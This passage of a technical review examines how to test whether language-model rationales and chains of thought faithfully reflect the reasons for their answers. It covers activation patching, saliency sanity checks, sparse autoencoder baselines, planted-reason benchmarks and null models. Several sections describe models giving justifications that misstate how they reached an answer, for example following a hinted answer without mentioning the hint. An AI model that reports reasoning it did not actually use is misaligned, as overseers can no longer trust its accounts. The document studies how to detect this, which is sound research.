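OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5 are driving models. Two general models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, were also unaffected by the false rationales when given the images. Without the images, they produced meaningless paths.

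When an edited rationale leaves the answer unchanged, hiding the other inputs helps explain why. OpenREAD could follow a rationale when it had no other information, so it apparently didn't need one when the images were visible. Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the rationale even without other information, which suggests that its path never depended on the rationale. Its developers had rewarded it in training for paths that matched its reasoning. If the result holds more widely, that reward produced paths that agreed with the reasoning but didn't depend on it. Ratings and texts can also agree without depending on each other in recommender systems that learn them separately.

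This evidence comes from one scene and four models, and Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye. It is also sometimes right to ignore a false statement. If the cameras show a green light, a safe driver should not brake because a text says the light is red. A fairer test would change a detail that the images leave open, so that a model could reasonably follow either version.

The larger benchmark in the same study has a broader but less direct test. The model is given a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and must both answer what the car should do and predict a new path. Orion left its path essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7%. Across the 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the predicted paths. But this correlation compares different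 models, so even a value of zero is compatible with a strong link between words and path within each model.

### Replacing hidden states

The tests so far treat the network as a closed box. Activation patching intervenes inside it, by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another. Yeo and colleagues use it to find out which internal states produced the answer, and then which produced the rationale. Their method has six steps:

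1. Clean run: give the model the original question and record every hidden state, along with the probability p(clean) of its answer.
2. Corrupted run: replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and record the probability p(corrupted) of the original answer.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer, substitute the hidden state from the clean run. Record the probability p(patched) of the original answer.
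4. Calculate the effect of that state, p(patched) − p(corrupted).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer to get a grid of effects for the answer. Do the same for the rationale, averaging over its tokens.
6. Compare the two grids by cosine similarity. Yeo and colleagues call the result Causal Faithfulness.

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run. If restoring one hidden state raises the corrupted run's probability to 0.5, that state has an effect of 0.3, half of the 0.6 difference between the runs. The score is high if the states that restore the answer also restore the rationale's words.

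In one example, Yeo and colleagues corrupted the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" by replacing "parents" with "action". The largest chat model they tested chose "loving couple", wrote that such a couple provides a nurturing environment, and scored 0.56. The smallest chat model chose the option "parents" and scored −0.06.

One reason to replace words instead of adding random noise is that noise can damage a model's understanding of the whole task. On ComVE, noise made a model give the two possible answers similar probabilities, whereas replacing words made it switch from one answer to the other. The same criticism applies to the noise test on T5, where heavy noise left the model unable to produce any answer.

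The main results are for Google's Gemma-2 models, with 100 items per dataset and the answer before the rationale:

| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2B, chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9B, base | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9B, chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B, base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 27B, chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Chat versions scored higher than base versions in all nine comparisons, and the largest models scored higher than the smallest. Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training makes rationales more faithful. But they gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models none, so this difference could explain part of the gap.

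The scores also conflict with those from CC-SHAP, which compares input words without using the network's hidden states. On CoS-E, the 27B chat model had the lowest CC-SHAP score of the six, 0.15, but the second-highest patching score. To argue that patching is more reliable, Yeo and colleagues looked at which words each method rated as important after an edit had changed the correct answer. Patching gave the edited words higher average scores than the rest in nearly 95% of items, compared with 12% for Shapley values. This comparison favours patching because the edited words are the only difference between the clean and corrupted runs, and patching can detect effects only where that difference has reached.

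The same feature can raise the score of an unfaithful rationale. Any text about parents depends partly on the word "parents", so restoring the hidden states at that word will help restore the text. The grids for the answer and for an unrelated sentence about parents could therefore look somewhat alike. A tester could find out how much of the score comes from this overlap by running the same comparison on a rationale from another model.

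Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the effects. If a model labels an e-SNLI pair from the hypothesis alone, editing the premise, as Yeo and colleagues do, would hardly change its answer. The score would then compare a grid of tiny, mostly accidental effects with the grid for the rationale. A tester should first confirm that the edit changes the answer, and exclude items where it doesn't.

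Patching requires the replacement to have as many tokens as the original words. In a model that reads from left to right, it gives no information about words before the edit. Testing 30 tokens after the edit in a network with 40 layers takes 1,200 patched runs, and only someone with access to the hidden states can do them. Each patched run also mixes states from two different questions, a combination the network never produces by itself, so the network may still behave abnormally even though word replacement keeps the corrupted input natural.

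## Checking that the sanity check itself works

Yeo and colleagues tried out activation patching on questions in which they had edited a few words, and confirmed that it gave those words high scores. They could judge the method because they knew in advance what it ought to find. Few checks on rationales have had such a trial, and without one nobody can tell whether unfaithful rationales would pass as often as faithful ones. Setting up a trial takes three steps:

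1. Name a property that every good explanation must have.
2. Build a case in which the property is absent.
3. Run the check on that case and confirm that it fails.

If the check passes in step 3, it isn't detecting the property, so its passes elsewhere are no evidence for it.

This reasoning follows earlier work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied heat maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's label. They noticed that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a photograph. The filter has no access to the classifier, yet its outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird".

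### Randomizing the weights

A classifier's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should depend on them. In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), and new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues removed the learned weights in three ways and drew the heat maps again:

- They replaced all the weights with random numbers.
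- They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down, until every layer was random.
- They randomized a single layer and left the others as training had left them.

They did this to Inception v3, a network for photographs that they divided into 17 blocks, and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the old and new maps using the rank correlation between pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

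| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | By gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | By the gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | By the product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | By a gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Depends on the measure |

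Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. A tester who judged by eye, or by absolute values alone, would have underestimated how much the integrated gradients maps depend on the weights.

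### Shuffling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues removed the relation between images and labels by shuffling the labels of the training images. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If the explanations for CT scans stayed the same when a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

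The Gradients and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have accepted them as explanations.

### Failing for other reasons

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that good attribution methods should be sensitive to a model's parameters, but argue that a method can fail the randomization test for reasons other than insensitivity to them. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation does badly when the tester randomizes weights, but in their experiments it predicted how blurring parts of an image would affect the classifier better than plain gradients did.

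One cause is the way testers measure similarity. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ(AB), SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ(A)μ(B) + C₁) / (μ(A)² + μ(B)² + C₁)] · [(2σ(AB) + C₂) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1. If a faithful method produces maps with a covariance of 0.6 before and after randomization, the similarity is about 0.6. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is about zero, which counts as the better result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and this may be part of the reason they do so well.

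The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model in place. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part with its learned weights and g is the upper part with random ones. If changing a pixel does not change φ, it cannot change the output for any g, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the VGG-16 network and randomized the rest. Hats and the outline of a fish stayed relevant, and lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carry the signal past a randomized layer, so the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Because the model had changed little, its explanation should have changed little too.

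This argument applies mainly to partial randomization. It doesn't answer the objection to Guided Backpropagation, whose maps persisted even when every layer was randomized. The blurring result also doesn't prove that a method depends on the model, since objects have outlines and covering them would disturb most classifiers. Binder and colleagues make a stronger case against using the test to rank methods. A tester should measure how much the model's output has changed before expecting an explanation to change.

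### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run into the same problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. They hope each feature corresponds to one concept. To score a feature, they have a language model read the texts that activate it and write a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active.

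*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. The two sets got similar automated interpretability scores in many settings, although the gap was clearer for the smallest models. Scores were close to chance when the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding. The metrics can therefore give low scores, but random weights often aren't enough to produce them.

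Random networks preserve some of the structure of their input text, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in the random ones features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This measure distinguished the trained models from the random ones, which the standard score did not.

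Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data while recovering only 7% to 9% of the features. On real hidden states, where nobody knows the true features, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed one component at random values or held it close to them:

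| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the hidden states | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing score measures whether someone can use the features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

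The closest results come mostly from a baseline that was only partly random. Its feature directions started at random but could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity with their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a good deal of learning. In the 2,304-dimensional hidden states, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that moves to the 0.8 limit can reach about 0.6 with almost any target.

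With directions fixed completely, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. An edit that did nothing would get about 0.50, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone. The fully random directions therefore scored much closer to an edit that did nothing than to the trained directions. But they matched the trained version on predicting concepts at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders. A baseline can support that criticism only to the extent that it lacks what the measure is supposed to detect.

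### Planting the true reason

A useful trial of a sanity check needs fluent rationales that are known to be unfaithful. Simply randomizing the model's weights doesn't produce them, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. Its rationales would differ from the originals under any measure, so the result would be uninformative.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava create them by editing what a model knows:

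1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit one copy of the model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should now answer no.
3. Write a rationale for each copy, one stating that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
4. Apply a faithfulness test to the first copy with each rationale in turn. The test should give the researcher rationale the higher score.

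Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does. If u is the true reason, v the false one, F the test's score and Z the set of pairs, then

D(F) = (1 / |Z|) · (number of pairs in Z with F(u) > F(v))

Both rationales are fluent, equally plausible, and support the same answer, so a test can't succeed by rewarding good writing.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this plan. In the analogy task, for example, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy of the model can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other copy has been changed to give some countries different capitals, so it can use only the fact that each city is in its country. The table gives each test's diagnosticity, first for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and then for Gemma-2 with 9 billion. The first three rows are for rationales written after the answer, and the rest are for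 reasoning written before it.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
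| Filler text | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Added mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Random guessing would score 0.50, and no test beats that significantly on every task and model. Paraphrasing comes closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. On the multi-step questions, no test beats chance significantly, though with only 200 items even a score of 0.56 could be due to chance. CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the rationale, scores 0.55 and 0.54 on fact-checking, barely better than guessing which of two short sentences is the true reason.

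### Ties count as failures

The zeros in the table look worse than they are because the formula requires the true reason to score strictly higher, so a tie counts against the test. A yes-or-no test often ties because it can give only two results. If it passed each rationale at random with probability q, it would favour the true reason in q(1 − q) of pairs, which is never more than 25%, so the fair baseline for such a test is well below 0.50.

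Ties probably account for the 0.000 on inserted words. Zaman and Srivastava inserted a random adjective or adverb into the question. Whether the word changes the answer doesn't depend on which rationale is under test, and neither rationale is likely to contain it. If every pair was a tie, counting each tie as half a success would turn 0.000 into 0.50. The test would then look uninformative rather than always wrong, which is a fairer description.

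Zaman and Srivastava also scored four of the tests on Qwen2.5 by how far the model's probabilities moved, to see how much the yes-or-no format matters. Every score rose, and the filler-text test on fact-checking went from 0.008 to 0.824. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic, but part of each increase comes from breaking ties, which even random numbers would do. On object counting, the filler-text test rose from 0.047 to only 0.432, and a score below 0.50 with few ties means that the test usually ranked the false reason higher.

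### Did the edits take hold?

The sanity check assumes that the edited model uses the planted fact. In most of the experiments, the edit is a statement in the prompt, which the model could ignore, so Zaman and Srivastava compared the two rationales by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. If the model uses the planted fact, the supposedly true rationale should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly every fact-checking pair but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the analogy edits contradict well-known facts about capitals. The analogy scores are therefore hard to use, including CC-SHAP's 0.345 on one model and 0.898 on the other.

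Even low perplexity is only indirect evidence that an edit worked. If the context says that Rihanna is a researcher, the model will assign that sentence a high probability whether or not it uses the fact to answer. The fact-checking task is a better check, because a successful edit should change the answer from yes to no. In the object-counting task, the edits leave the correct number unchanged, so the answer can't show whether they worked.

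When Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen2.5 with MEMIT, a method that alters the model's weights, the scores were lower on average and the ranking of the tests changed. Larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement.

Fine-tuning is another way to plant a reason. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers drew five random weights for a simulated person's preferences and trained a model on 5,000 choices that followed from them. The weights never appeared in the training text. The researchers could ask the model how much it valued each attribute and compare its report with the true weights. Models without this training served as a control, since they had no way to learn the weights. Their reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the true weights, so common sense about what people prefer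 isn't enough to pass. A model that passes may still be reciting a fact about its preferences that it learned in training, without any access to how it makes a choice.

### Tests that disagree

When the real reason for a prediction is unknown, a tester can still compare tests with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank compared tests on Llama 2-7b with e-SNLI and found pass rates from 1% to 65%. The tests at the two extremes examined different texts. The 65% came from inserting words and reading the rationale written after the answer, and the 1% from suggesting an answer and reading the reasoning written before it. But five tests gave a pass rate for reasoning written before the answer, and those rates still ranged from 1% to 58%. Part of the spread is noise, since the older tests' results varied considerably across Parcalabescu and Frank's three runs.

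Disagreement alone doesn't show which test is faulty. GPT-2's results are more helpful, because its insensitivity to edits makes it an accidental null model. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, it answered 34% of questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. It still passed the word-insertion test 91% of the time, the highest rate of the 11 models, because the test counts an unchanged answer as a pass. Any test that ranks GPT-2 first is giving high scores for insensitivity, and a tester can learn this without first defining faithfulness.

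### People's judgements as a yardstick

A third way to evaluate tests is to compare them with human labels. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of reasoning from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and commonly misunderstood facts. Two experts marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for reasoning that defends an answer fixed in advance and for steps that don't connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

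Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against these labels. Language models prompted as judges did best overall. On the logic questions, with reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, the best judge had an F1 score of 77.7, compared with 47.9 for adding a mistake to the reasoning and 35.4 for random guessing. The judge's lead was much smaller on the questions about facts with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it scored 50.9 and paraphrasing scored 46.9.

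The experts couldn't observe how the models reached their answers, so they judged by visible signs in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here, because a model may actually reason by a badly connected chain, and a report of that chain is then faithful. A judge model reads the same text and can pick up the same signs, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the internal process of the model being judged. The experts agreed closely, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.97, but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

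In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) re-analysed the benchmark and found that its labels are correlated with whether the answer is correct. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A detector that guesses at random would score 0.50.

| Signal | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
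|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | n/a | n/a |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful chains worked as well as or better than every purpose-built measure except the judge. In the data Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of unfaithful chains led to wrong answers, but in the counts Shen and colleagues published the share was 52%, so it depends on the release. The difference in the measures' performance between correct and wrong answers is harder to dismiss. Among wrong answers, only the judge was detectably better than chance.

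Step removal pointed the wrong way. For a chain of T steps and an answer a, it scores

(1 / T) · Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain, because the answer depends on more of the steps. But among correct answers, chains the experts considered faithful averaged 0.230, while those they considered after-the-fact defences averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem recovers the answer when a step is missing, whereas a model that has made up a defence does not. The score would then measure only how strongly the answer depends on the text.

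The conflict could also be due to faulty labels, since the experts probably knew which answers were correct. To avoid this problem, Angdembay and colleagues made a second set of chains without human labels. They gave models a hint on problems the models had just got wrong, and kept the chains that switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the genuine chains in this set came from problems the models had solved unaided, where missing steps should matter least. The second set therefore supports the explanation about coupling more than it supports the experts' labels.

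Sun makes a related point about benchmarks with built-in answers. Each benchmark's faithfulness labels are relative to one task design and one kind of intervention, and nobody has a gold standard that covers all designs and interventions.

### Null models for labels and rationales

A check on label-rationale association needs null models that write fluent rationales and predict labels well, but lack the link. The possibility that worried Wiegreffe and colleagues, a large network that learns both tasks without shared information, describes such a model. There are several ways to build something close to it:

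| Null model | What links its label and rationale | A check that passes it is responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate I→O and I→R models, with their outputs joined | Only the shared input | Difficulty, or damage to the input |
| I→O, then a separate IO→R model | The text of the label | The explicit link |
| Joint model trained on rationales shuffled among items with the same label | The label, but nothing specific to the item | The kind of label |
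| Joint model trained on correct rationales and shuffled labels | Shared parameters and input | Shared parameters as such |

If the tester shuffles the rationales across the whole dataset, the joint model can only learn to write fluent sentences unrelated to the item, and almost any check would fail it. If the tester shuffles them only among items with the same label, an e-SNLI model would learn to follow "contradiction" with a sentence that sounds like a contradiction but describes other people. When noise changed the label, the style of the rationale would change too, so a loosely scored noise test might pass the model. That would show that the test can't detect more than the explicit link between label and rationale. Shuffling within labels doesn't suit CoS-E v1.0, where few items share a label.

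Training on shuffled labels is the closest counterpart to Adebayo and colleagues' second test, which they ran on image classifiers. The network would memorise arbitrary labels while still learning to write rationales that describe the input. On new items, it would produce a label and a rationale from the same text, but the two would be unrelated. In the noise test, slight noise would probably change the memorised labels but not the rationales, so the model could fail because its labels are fragile rather than because the link between label and rationale is missing.

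Researchers have tried parts of this programme. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not publish noise results for their separate I→O (input to output) and I→R (input to rationale) models. Their quality scores for I→R's rationales can't validate a check, because those scores also reflect how often I→R writes a rationale for a wrong answer. A null model should match the real one in accuracy and fluency, so that the two differ only in whether the rationales are tied to the predictions.

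The substitution experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes closer because it effectively joins two separate models at the output, with their labels matched. The models' own explanations kept their small advantage even over substitutes from stronger models. The advantage was also significant for Gemma 3, which writes no hidden text before it responds, so the hidden text that many other models write may be one source of the advantage but does not fully explain it.

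A null model can also be too artificial. Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answers to mathematics problems and told them to justify those answers. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could tell these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models. But on Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, the same kind of classifier scored 0.431, no better than chance, at separating chains that experts had marked as unfaithful from faithful ones. Classifiers trained on the hinted chains scored 0.616. A check that detects rationales a model was told to write may therefore miss those that arise without instructions.

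A sanity check can also wrongly fail every model. Testing for this requires a case where the prediction certainly depends on the stated reasons. The I→R;R→O pipeline is one, because its second model predicts the label from the rationale without being given the question. If editing the rationale to support another answer rarely changed the pipeline's label, the edits would be too weak to reveal dependence in any other model.

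Null models can also replace the loose thresholds of the T5 study. A tester could train the same null B times from different random starting points, run the check on each, and count the number m that score at least as high as the real model. The probability of so high a result without a link is then about

p = (1 + m) / (1 + B)

If none of 19 null models scores as high as the tested model, p is 0.05. Training that many is feasible for networks as small as T5-Base. For a commercial model, whose weights the tester can't retrain, the practical alternative is to substitute rationales from other models that gave the same answer.
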